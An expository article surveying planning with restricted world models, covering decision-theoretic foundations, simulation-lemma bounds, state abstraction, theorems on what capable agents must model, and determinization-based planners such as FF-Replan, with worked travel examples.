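# Planning with restricted world models in language model agents

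## What a restricted world model is

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. An agent that plans therefore needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the state of the world that will follow an action. No agent can model everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of weather forecasting, where a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures the aspects relevant to the weather and can omit the rest. A restricted world model leaves out some details of the state, some actions or some possible outcomes.

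A world model is restricted relative to a fuller one. In a maze or a board game, the fuller model exists because somebody wrote down the rules. For an agent that books travel or repairs software, nobody has a fuller model, so researchers learn what the agent's model lacks from the agent's mistakes or by examining the agent's internals.

### States, actions and predictions

Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process. A state *s* is a description of the world at one moment, and an action *a* is something the agent can do in that state. The transition probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that state *s′* comes next if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is a number that measures how good it is to take action *a* in state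 *s*. A goal is a simple kind of reward that is positive for reaching certain states and zero otherwise. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

A traveller has to catch a flight. The train to the airport costs £10, and a taxi costs £50 and always gets there. The train operator cancels one train in ten, and the traveller hears of a cancellation only when it is too late for a taxi. Missing the flight costs her £500. The expected cost of the train is £10 + 0.1 × £500 = £60, so she should take the £50 taxi.

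Usually the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives an observation *o* that depends on the state, and it has a history of past observations and actions to go on. From these it can form a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, given everything observed so far. After each action and observation the belief *b* changes by the rule

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *s′*) × Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

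The sum uses the world model to project the old belief forward, and the factor in front gives more weight to the states in which the new observation was likely. Updating the belief exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many possible states, so most agents keep something that is easier to update. The information an agent keeps from one step to the next in order to choose its actions is called the agent state. It may be the full history, a belief state or a few lines of notes.

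Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, distinguish belief, reward and world model using the example of a robot asked for a cup. The robot's belief is where the cup might be, its reward is finding the cup quickly, and its world model covers the routes to the likely places and the obstacles on the way. They add that the model in an agent's mind may differ from the actual world, as when a basketball lands somewhere other than where the thrower imagined. An error like this is a different fault from a restriction, although a restriction can cause errors.

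### Planning as search, and why it has to be cut down

An agent with a world model plans by searching. It starts from the current state, picks a possible action, predicts the next state, and repeats the process from that predicted state. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. The agent compares rollouts and acts on the best one. Its planning depth is the number of future steps it considers before acting.

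The number of rollouts is a problem because *k* actions at every step and a depth of *d* give *k^d* action sequences, and chance multiplies them further. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, or about thirty choices per move. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. He calls this a rough estimate, based on his own trial with two positions.

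Herbert Simon's 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation offered a model of choice for organisms "of limited computational ability", an idea he later called bounded rationality. He was arguing against the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows his options and calculates the best of them. An organism with limited computational ability may simplify its model of the situation "in order to bring the model within the range of ...". It considers only a subset of its options, sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first option that is good enough. Simon had little data for this and called his method casual empiricism, but he expected the gaps between the simplified model and reality to explain much of how organisms and organisations behave.

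The statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion starting from a theory of perfectly consistent choice. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) takes the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme, where a person would have to choose one policy for their whole life against every possible state of the world, and calls this "utterly ridiculous". Even a picnic would be too complex to plan this way. People therefore confine their attention to a small world in which they can look before they leap, though Savage admits that he cannot state criteria for choosing one. Economists and statisticians often forget that the theory is restricted to small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers treat it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

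### Three restrictions of the model

**Details of the state.** The traveller does not model the train's colour or who else is on it, so she treats situations that differ only in those details as the same. A rule that groups states this way is called a state abstraction. Savage gives the example of a dozen eggs, one of them brown. If a cook cares only about the brown egg, her small world has two states, rotten and good. Each covers the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of rotten and good among the other eleven eggs.

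Leaving out a detail that matters can make an orderly world look random. If the operator cancels trains only when it snows, a model without the weather can only give each train, say, a one in ten chance of being cancelled. Savage showed that an omission can also distort the probabilities inferred from someone's choices. In one of his examples, a man called Jones may get a convertible, which is worth more to him if he manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the holiday has an even chance, and that the car is worth 3 with the holiday and 1 without. A ticket that gives him the car if the holiday happens is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to Jones, and a ticket that gives him the car if the holiday falls through is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer whose small world gives the convertible one fixed value will see that Jones values the first ticket three times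 as much as the second, and conclude that he puts the chance of the holiday at 75 per cent. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his conditions for consistent choice and still give probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world. He thought this was unlikely to cause trouble in practice, but he could not find a usable test for it. A restricted model's internal consistency therefore does not show that its omissions were safe.

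**Actions.** The night bus would get the traveller there, but she never thinks of it, so it is outside the set of actions for which she predicts anything. Simon similarly distinguished all the alternatives open to an organism from the subset it "considers", and he suggested that an organism widens the subset when nothing in it is satisfactory. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, *What can I do here?* (2020) formalized this restriction using affordances. An affordance is an action that can achieve its intended result in the present situation. For example, a door affords opening if it is unlocked. Modelling only the affordances should reduce the computation needed for planning and make the model easier to learn from data. However, *What can I do here?* acknowledges that somebody has to specify the intended results in advance.

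**Outcomes.** A reduced model keeps only some of the possible outcomes of each action. The traveller's model, for example, includes trains but leaves out cancellation. The extreme case is determinization, which replaces every action that has uncertain results with actions that have one certain result each. On the numbers above, her reduced model puts the train at £10 and the taxi at £50, so she takes the train. This is the wrong choice because cancellation leads to a dead end, a state from which she can no longer reach her goal. But if she hears of the cancellation early enough to call a taxi, she can replan, which means making a new plan when the world departs from what the model predicted. The train then costs 10 + 0.1 × 50 = £15 on average, and the reduced model has picked the right action with a tenth of the thinking. The harm in leaving out an outcome therefore depends on how bad its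 consequences are as well as how often it happens.

Savage kept the first restriction apart from the third. A smaller world in his sense neglects distinctions between states, whereas ignoring some states outright is another sort of contraction, which he thought useful when a person regards those states as virtually impossible. (His "state" covers everything a person is uncertain about, including whether the train will run, so to ignore a state is to drop an outcome.)

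### Looking fewer steps ahead

A planner can also save effort by stopping the search early while keeping its model intact. Suppose the traveller books a cheap flight that lands after the last bus into town. She knows the bus timetable, so her model contains the state "stranded at midnight", but she never ran it far enough forward to get there. Simon also described how a chess player can search only as far as a planning horizon and estimate how good the position is at that point instead of examining everything beyond it.

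A traveller can be stranded at an airport because she stopped planning too early or because her model of the world leaves out the last bus. More search would help in the first case but not in the second. (When more search is worthwhile is a separate question, which theorists study as the value of computation.) The two limits also have separate mathematical results. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) cites earlier work on the length of the planning horizon and on models limited to affordances, then extends the latter to actions that last many steps. Such actions make planning depth harder to measure, because two steps in a model where "travel to the airport" is one action reach further than a thousand steps in a model of individual footsteps.

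Different fields have different names for restricted world models. Reinforcement learning researchers use "state abstraction" and "partial model", and the second term covers two of the restrictions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes partial models that predict the results of only some actions in some states from those that predict only some parts of the state. Researchers in probabilistic planning, which deals with actions whose results are uncertain, use "reduced model" and "determinization". Determinization turns such a problem into one that can be solved by a classical planner, a program that assumes every action has a single certain result. Psychologists use "construal" for the simplified version of a problem that a person holds in mind while planning. Zhu notes that the term "world model" also has several uses, including for learned simulators,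 video generators and even policies that merely behave as if they contained a world model.

### Where a language model agent keeps its world model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A language model agent is a language model that a controlling program runs in a loop. At each step, the program gives the model a text called the context, which contains the task and what has happened so far. The model produces an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The program uses a tool to carry out the action and adds the result to the context as a new observation. In the terms above, the context holds the history and the language model serves as the policy.

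The agent can choose each action in the loop without explicitly predicting its effects. If it does have a world model, the model can go in any of four places.

The first is the network itself, which includes its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular text while producing an output. Text contains many accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, so Zhu argues that learning to predict text could also teach a network the consequences of actions. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, notes that a conventional world model stores the current state as a variable, while a language model derives it again from the context at every pass. Dubois also claims that every language model is a world model by definition, with the text so far as the state and "append this token" as the action. This is formally correct,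 but Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial, and a model of how a text gets longer does not predict what happens to a company's records when an agent deletes a file. Whether a network also represents effects of that kind has to be measured.

The second place is written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts. Hu and Shu compare two kinds, using a toy puzzle about stacking blocks. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model tends to list only actions, such as "pick up the red block" and "put it on the blue one". In Reasoning via Planning, a method from 2023, the model also writes down the state it predicts after each action, which here is the arrangement of the blocks. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare alternatives. Hu and Shu blame missing states for plans that contain impossible moves. Their examples come from GPT-4, a 2023 model,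 so they don't show how often current models leave out the state.

Third, the agent may keep a summary or a memory. On a long task the context fills up, and many agents replace old material with notes, such as which tests fail and which files have changed. These notes describe the present state and do not predict the next one, but every prediction starts from them. They are a state abstraction written in ordinary language, and the agent loses whatever they omit unless it can look it up or observe it again.

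The fourth place is a separate simulator, a second model (or a second role for the same model) that takes a proposed action and predicts the resulting observation. WebDreamer, for instance, simulates web pages with a language model so that an agent can try out an action before committing to it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists a growing number of such systems. One advantage of a simulator is that researchers can test its predictions directly. However, *Internalizing the Future* (2026) notes that a simulator adds computation at every step and may not match the policy that relies on it. The paper proposes training the agent itself to look ahead instead.

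Real agents mix these. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a current agent's world model is usually scattered across prompts, weights, searchable stores of text, tools and the code of the controlling program, which makes it hard to inspect and update. The parts can also contradict each other. For example, a language model may correctly answer, when asked, that deleting a certain folder could break a program, then write a plan that deletes the folder without allowing for that outcome. The restriction is then in the written plan but not in the weights, so anyone who tested only one of them would misjudge the agent.

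## What theory allows a model to leave out, and at what cost

A traveller whose model omits cancelled trains expects her journey to cost £10, but it costs £60 on average. Theorists have worked out how large such an error can be. They have also worked out what an agent's model must contain if the agent succeeds at many tasks. Both approaches give roughly the same answer about when a rare outcome starts to matter.

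### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a policy's value in an inaccurate model can differ from its value in the real world. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *g^t*, where the discount *g* is below 1. An agent that collected the full reward at every step forever would have a value of 1/(1 − *g*), which is 10 when *g* = 0.9 and 100 when *g* = 0.99. Theorists call 1/(1 − *g*) the effective horizon because rewards much further away add little to the value.

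Now suppose that a model gets the rewards right but omits an outcome of probability *p* at each step, and shares the missing probability among the outcomes it keeps. According to the lemma, the value of any fixed policy shifts by at most

*gp* / (1 − *g*)².

One factor of 1/(1 − *g*) arises because a single wrong prediction can make the agent lose all its later reward, and the other because the model can be wrong again at every step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors about rewards are less severe than errors about transitions because they have only one of these factors.

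The lemma overstates the damage, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. Its usual proof adds a fresh error of *p* at every step, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the overlap between the true distribution over states and the predicted one. At least a fraction 1 − *p* of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero and never goes below it. Their limit on the shift is

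1/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)).

For an omitted outcome with a probability of 1 per cent, the two formulas give these limits:

| Discount *g* | Highest possible value | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The bound in the last column can't be improved without further assumptions, because there is a case that reaches it. In this case, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1 per cent chance per step of entering a dead end with no reward. With *g* = 0.99, a model that omits the dead end estimates the value at 100, while the true value is 50.3. The true value is about 8 per cent below the model's estimate at a horizon of 10 steps, 50 per cent below at 100 steps and 91 per cent below at 1,000. As a rough rule, omitting a dead end that has probability *p* per step becomes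 serious when the horizon approaches 1/*p* steps.

This is a worst case, and most omissions do much less harm. If the agent loses one step's reward when the omitted outcome occurs and then continues, the value at *g* = 0.99 shifts by about 1 out of 100 instead of 49.7.

The lemma also compares a single policy in the model and in the world, whereas a planner picks whichever policy looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the planner's loss is at most twice the limit above, because the model's estimate may be too high for the policy the planner picks and too low for the one it should have picked. If the model omits only dead ends, its estimates are never too low, so the factor of two disappears. The loss can also be much smaller than the error. The traveller's model is wrong about the train by £50, but taking the train instead of the £50 taxi costs her only £10 more on average.

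Another version of the lemma, for models learned from data, replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error on the data, and adds a term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that collected the data. This term can be large for a planner, because a planner looks for the actions that its model rates most highly, and these may be actions that nobody took when collecting the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that sharper analysis of the lemma has little left to offer, so further progress has to come from changing what a model is trained to get right.

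### Which situations a planner can treat as one

Some details can go at no cost at all. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the possibilities in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). The value of an action here means the expected sum of rewards from taking it and then following some policy. Their five rules, from the strictest to the loosest, treat two states as one if:

1. every action earns the same reward in both states and leads to each group of states with the same probability;
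2. every action has the same value in both, whatever policy follows it;
3. every action has the same value in both, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards;
4. the two states share a best action, and that action has the same value in both;
5. the two states share a best action.

Each rule allows all the mergers that the stricter rules allow, and usually more. A planner that uses any of the first four rules still finds a policy that is optimal in the full problem. A planner that uses the fifth may not, which is surprising, since the agent should do the same thing in both merged states.

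Merging states that call for the same action can still lead to a bad plan if an earlier choice depends on the difference between them. Suppose a traveller can walk to a hotel with vacant rooms, worth 10 to her, or to a full one, worth nothing. Her best action on arrival is to ask at the desk in either case. A model that merges the two hotels contains only "at a hotel", worth 5 on average. If the walk to the hotel with rooms is longer, and this reduces the value of going there by 1, the planner sends her to the full hotel because it compares 4 with 5 when the true values are 9 and 0.

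Exact equality is rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore relaxed the rules to near equality. Take the third rule and let the values of an action in merged states differ by up to *ε*. The errors accumulate along the horizon, so the values that the planner computes can be off by *ε*/(1 − *g*). Choosing actions by values with that much error costs at most

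2*ε* / (1 − *g*)².

With *ε* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With *g* = 0.99, the formula gives a bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100. A larger *ε* lets the planner merge more states, but a long horizon calls for a small *ε*.

The looser exact rules are difficult to use in practice. To apply the third one, a designer has to know the optimal value of every action, and anyone who knows that has already solved the problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Abel's thesis, gives this as a reason to prefer approximate rules.

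### Models that are right only about value

A model can also be wrong about what happens next and still produce good plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues named the condition for this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). To evaluate an action, a planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state. For a given set of policies and a given set of functions that assign values to states, two models are value equivalent if this calculation gives the same result in both.

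For example, a model in which the train always runs and always costs £60 is value equivalent to the true one for a traveller who cares only about average cost. She will never see that ticket price, but planning with the model still leads her to the correct choice, which is to take the taxi. So a determinization can be harmless if it includes the cost of the missing outcome in the outcome it keeps.

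The equivalence holds only while the questions stay the same. If the traveller wants to know whether she will be at her sister's wedding, the model with the £60 train is useless, because in it she always arrives. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and value functions grow, until only the true model is left. They use the principle to explain the success of programs such as MuZero, a game player from DeepMind, which learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reconstruct the board. Fewer omissions of this kind are safe for an agent that takes instructions from users, because its objective is not fixed as it is in a game.

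### Worse models and shorter horizons

If errors grow with the horizon, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), where they planned with models estimated from limited data and judged the plans at a long horizon. Planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used for judging, which shortens the planning horizon, often produced better plans. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data.

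They explain this as overfitting. With a long horizon, many different policies could be optimal under some model, so a planner with little data is likely to pick one that looks good only because of noise. A shorter horizon reduces the number of such policies, but it also makes the planner undervalue distant rewards, so shortening the horizon too far does more harm than good.

Their explanation concerns noise, but something similar holds for omissions. A discount of 0.99 is mathematically the same as a 1 per cent chance at each step that everything ends, and Lobel and Parr observe that the worst kind of transition error acts like a change in the discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can take a reward of 0.3 now or work through twenty steps for a reward of 1. The model omits a 10 per cent chance at each step that the project is ruined. With a discount of 0.99, the project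 is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 in the model, so the agent chooses it. Its true value is about 0.1, because only 12 per cent of such projects succeed. With a discount of 0.9, the project is worth 0.12 in the model, and the agent correctly takes the 0.3.

The smaller discount factor works here because it makes up for the risk the model leaves out. But it applies that risk to every plan, so the agent would also turn down a safe twenty-step project. An agent that knew which steps were dangerous would do better to add their risk back to the model than to shorten its horizon.

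### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can calculate the transition probabilities of its environment from its policy. This result counts against the view of some researchers who have doubted that agents need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

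The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. It is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate *δ* if its chance of achieving every goal of depth *n* or less is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance for that goal.

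A researcher can offer the agent either-or goals and watch its first action, without looking inside the agent. To find out how often trains are cancelled, for instance, the researcher could set the goal "make 20 trips and have at most *k* cancellations, or make 20 trips and have more than *k*". The agent has to commit to one half of the goal at the start, say by pressing one of two buttons. The researcher begins with *k* = 0 and raises it until the agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". If one train in ten is cancelled, the chance of at most one cancellation in 20 trips is 39 per cent and the chance of at most two is 68 per cent. A good agent therefore switches at *k* = 2, and 2/20 gives the correct rate of 0.1.

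Theorem 1 bounds the error of the estimates. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the estimate differs from it by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The maximum error shrinks as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it doesn't exceed that rate on deep enough goals. For a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 11, the error for a transition of probability 0.5 is at most √(0.5/9) = 0.24. For a transition of probability 0.01, it is at most √(0.0198/9) = 0.047, which is nearly five times the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero and the agent would still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

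In the proof, *N* attempts at a transition take a depth of 2*N* + 1, so a depth of 11 covers only five train trips. If one train in ten is cancelled, the chance that all five run is 59 per cent. Even a perfect agent would therefore bet on no cancellations, as would an agent that thought trains always ran.

If each trip has a 1 per cent chance of being cancelled, an agent that rounds this chance to zero will always bet on no cancellations. That bet is first wrong at 69 trips, when at least one cancellation becomes more likely than none. With an allowed failure rate of 0.1, the agent can keep betting on "none" up to 74 trips. The theorem's bound is looser and rules out an estimate of zero only above 110 trips, or a depth of 221. In general, the bound rules out zero after a little over 1/*p* attempts, where *p* is the true probability. This is similar to the simulation lemma's figure for when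 an omitted dead end becomes serious.

Richens and colleagues conclude that agents which are imperfect, or which pursue only goals of limited depth, need "relatively sparse world models covering the more common transitions". However, the failure rate is measured relative to the best possible chance of success, so if a goal can be achieved only through a 1 per cent outcome, the agent still has to try for it. The agent may not have a good estimate of how rare that outcome is.

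Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Such an agent can be optimal at all of these goals even if its policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and this ranking is the same whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8 per cent. An agent that plans several steps ahead must weigh one chance against a combination of others, so it needs to know how large the chances are.

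Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem describes. This is encouraging, although a 20-state environment is much simpler than a web browser.

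The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They can recover the actual probabilities because they assume the agent succeeds, whereas Savage assumed only that a person's choices are consistent and so could infer only what the person believes.

The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible actions such as deleting a file with no backup or sending an email. Under the simulation lemma, an omission from the model can do the most damage in these cases, so an agent's competence at recoverable tasks is weak evidence that its world model covers irreversible ones.

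### Hidden states and uneven skill

Language model agents rarely see the full state, and they often choose actions with some randomness. Cifuentes (2026) extended Theorem 1 to both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which part of each either-or goal to pursue would have a failure rate of one half and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that for deterministic agents, much simpler goals that offer a choice between only two sequences are enough.

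Cifuentes's result for hidden states applies even to an agent that receives the same observation in every state. The proof's goals have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to make the required attempts, and only its first choice has to be right. It may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might fail if delays were penalized. An agent working for a user usually has deadlines and often has to judge success from what it can see, so this extension is less informative about such agents than its title suggests.

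In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that a researcher can reset the environment and return the agent to the same history to question it repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Imperfect resets add only a small error.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over goals, which is closer to how people evaluate real agents. It also examines what an agent must remember. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening after one and a 10 per cent chance after the other, and the agent has to bet on whether it will happen. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way in both. It will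 then win half its bets on average, whichever way it bets, when it could have won 90 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of the achievable success. An agent with low average losses therefore cannot often have the same memory after histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

This limit applies to agent states, including a language model agent's notes, but it still lets an agent forget a great deal. If the event has a 60 per cent chance after one history and a 90 per cent chance after another, the best bet is the same, so an agent can merge the two histories without doing worse on that bet. To recover the exact chance from an agent's choices, Nayebi has to offer the same bet against lotteries with a range of known odds. An agent can also safely drop distinctions that none of the goals test.

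Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct criticism in *World Models in Pieces*. They doubt that any real agent keeps to one failure rate across all goals up to a given depth. They prove that a deterministic agent without memory, unless it is optimal, will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. The proof does not cover agents that remember their history, as language model agents do, and Richens and colleagues never assumed competence at unlimited depth. The criticism is still fair, because an agent may handle most of a website very well but almost always fail at the checkout form, and a worst-case failure rate would then describe only its performance on the form.

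Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For a failure rate of 0.1 and *n* = 11, their bound on the error is 0.083 at a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.24 from Theorem 1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 0.053, which is no improvement on Theorem 1. An agent's success is still least informative about rare outcomes. Their basic algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model only where that probability is already known. Other theorems, on agents that model only their affordances, are discussed later with the experiments on partial models.

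### The cost of choosing a simplification

The theorems so far concern how a restricted model affects the quality of plans, but planning also takes time and computation. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Russell and Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own value. That value is the expected gain from acting on the computation's result instead of acting now, minus what is lost by the delay. By this measure, a computation that cannot change what the agent does has no value, even if it improves the model.

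Suppose the traveller thinks the operator is equally likely to cancel 5 or 15 per cent of trains. On average the train still costs £60, so without further thought she takes the £50 taxi. She could work out the true rate from a list of past journeys on her phone. If it is 5 per cent, the train costs £35 and she saves £15 by switching. If it is 15 per cent, she takes the taxi as before. The calculation therefore saves her £7.50 on average, so she should do it if she values the time it takes at £5, but not if she values it at £10.

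But the arithmetic she did to find this out also took time. To decide whether it was worth doing, she would need another calculation, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stop the regress with approximations. Their agent estimates the value of one computation at a time, as if it were going to act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation, but the agent can undervalue two computations that are useful only together, because each looks useless by itself.

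Choosing a restricted model leads to the same regress. If a planner could drop any of 20 details from a problem, it would have 2²⁰, or about a million, simplified versions to choose from. If planning in each version took a thousandth of the work of planning in the full problem, trying them all would take about a thousand times as much work as planning in the full problem. To score the versions, the planner would also have to know how well each plan does in the full problem, which is what it was trying to avoid working out.

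An agent doesn't have to search for the best simplification. It can use a fixed rule, either chosen in advance by a designer or learned from earlier problems, so that the work of finding the rule is spread over many plans. It can also start with very little and add details only when it encounters them during planning, as people do according to a recent account called just-in-time construal. None of these methods guarantees that the omitted details were safe to omit.

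## Classical planners that ignore unlikely outcomes

Determinization simplifies every problem in the same way. The planner removes the uncertainty from every action and replans if something unexpected happens. Researchers have tested determinization since 2004 on problems whose full models they wrote themselves, so they can often compare its plans with the best possible ones.

### How determinization works

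Suppose a robot arm has to stack blocks. When it tries to pick one up, it succeeds 75 per cent of the time and otherwise drops it on the table. Single-outcome determinization keeps one result for each action, usually the most likely, so in the planner's model the arm always picks up the block. All-outcomes determinization turns each possible result into a separate action, so the model contains two actions, "pick up the block" and "drop the block on the table", and both always work.

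A classical planner searches this model for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The agent carries out the sequence one action at a time and checks the state after each. If the arm has dropped a block, the agent calls the planner again from the new state, with the block on the table. It continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

This saves a lot of work. If each of twenty actions has two possible outcomes, a complete plan may have to cover 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of outcomes, while a plan in the determinized model covers one.

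Both versions discard the probabilities. The single-outcome model may also omit a result that the goal depends on. The all-outcomes model keeps every result, so the planner picks an action only if it begins some sequence that could reach the goal. But that sequence could have a one-in-a-million chance of working, because the model lets the planner choose whichever results it needs.

### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

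*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that follows this procedure using a classical planner called FF. The program won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, which surprised researchers because most of the other entrants reasoned about probabilities. A server simulated the world. It sent each planner a state, received an action and returned the next state. Planners had 15 minutes to attempt each problem 30 times, and the organisers counted the attempts that reached the goal.

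The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. Fourteen of the 20 problems were about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, and it succeeded in all 30 attempts on 12 of them. A failed action does little harm in these problems, because the arm drops a block on the table or a truck arrives in the wrong city.

FF-Replan did much worse where failures were serious. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block may detonate when the arm puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath. FF-Replan succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts, though no other entrant succeeded at all. In a driving problem where a flat tyre on the wrong road is a dead end, it succeeded in 7 attempts, while one rival succeeded in all 30. It also failed every attempt at a travel problem in which each action has only a very small chance of being completed on any one try. The most likely outcome of each action was no change,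 so no plan in its model could reach the goal. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version, which solved this problem every time.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the all-outcomes version on the 2006 competition problems, and it beat the official winner in eight of nine domains. They wrote that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and they did not conclude that probabilities are unimportant. In one domain with flat tyres, for example, the program succeeded 82 per cent of the time, but many of the problems needed no careful choice of route, and in others the car seemed to have been lucky.

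Little and Thiebaux (2007) developed this objection in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if it has features that put a replanner at a disadvantage, such as an avoidable dead end. The blogger treszkai (2018) retells their example of a stranded climber, who can call for help or climb down alone with a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall, after which replanning is impossible. Climbing down takes fewer steps and usually works, so a planner that uses either determinization will choose it.

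### When it is safe to ignore a failure

Suppose an agent can take a one-step shortcut that works 95 per cent of the time or a three-step route that always works. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out the shortcut's 5 per cent chance of failure, so the planner chooses the shortcut because it is shorter.

If a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, the agent tries again, and the shortcut takes 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 steps on average. The model is slightly wrong but still leads to the right choice. The shortcut would be the better choice even if it worked only 40 per cent of the time, as it would then take 2.5 steps on average.

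If failure is a dead end, an agent that makes twenty such choices in a row succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The safe routes would have taken 60 steps and always succeeded. Even a 1 per cent chance of a dead end per choice eventually becomes serious, after about a hundred choices by the simulation lemma's rough rule.

Many failures fall between these two cases. If the agent needs *c* extra steps to undo a failure and get back to where it started, the shortcut takes

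(1 + 0.05*c*) / 0.95

steps on average, so it beats the safe route as long as *c* is below 37. Whether a planner can ignore an outcome therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse as well as how likely it is.

### Planning for a few exceptions

One way to repair determinization is to restore some of the missing outcomes. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, divide the outcomes of each action into primary outcomes and exceptions. The planner allows for any number of primary outcomes but at most *k* exceptions. The model adds a counter to the state, which starts at *k* and falls by one with each exception. While the counter is above zero, the model contains every outcome with its true probability. When the counter reaches zero, the model contains only the primary outcomes, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. An agent that has used up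 its exceptions makes a new plan and resets the counter. FF-Replan's winning version is the case with one primary outcome per action and *k* = 0.

In the shortcut example, *k* = 1 is enough to correct the plan. The counter falls only when a shortcut fails, so the model includes the 5 per cent risk at every choice until then. After a dead end, there is no second failure to plan for. If it takes two separate failures to reach a dead end, the planner may need *k* = 2.

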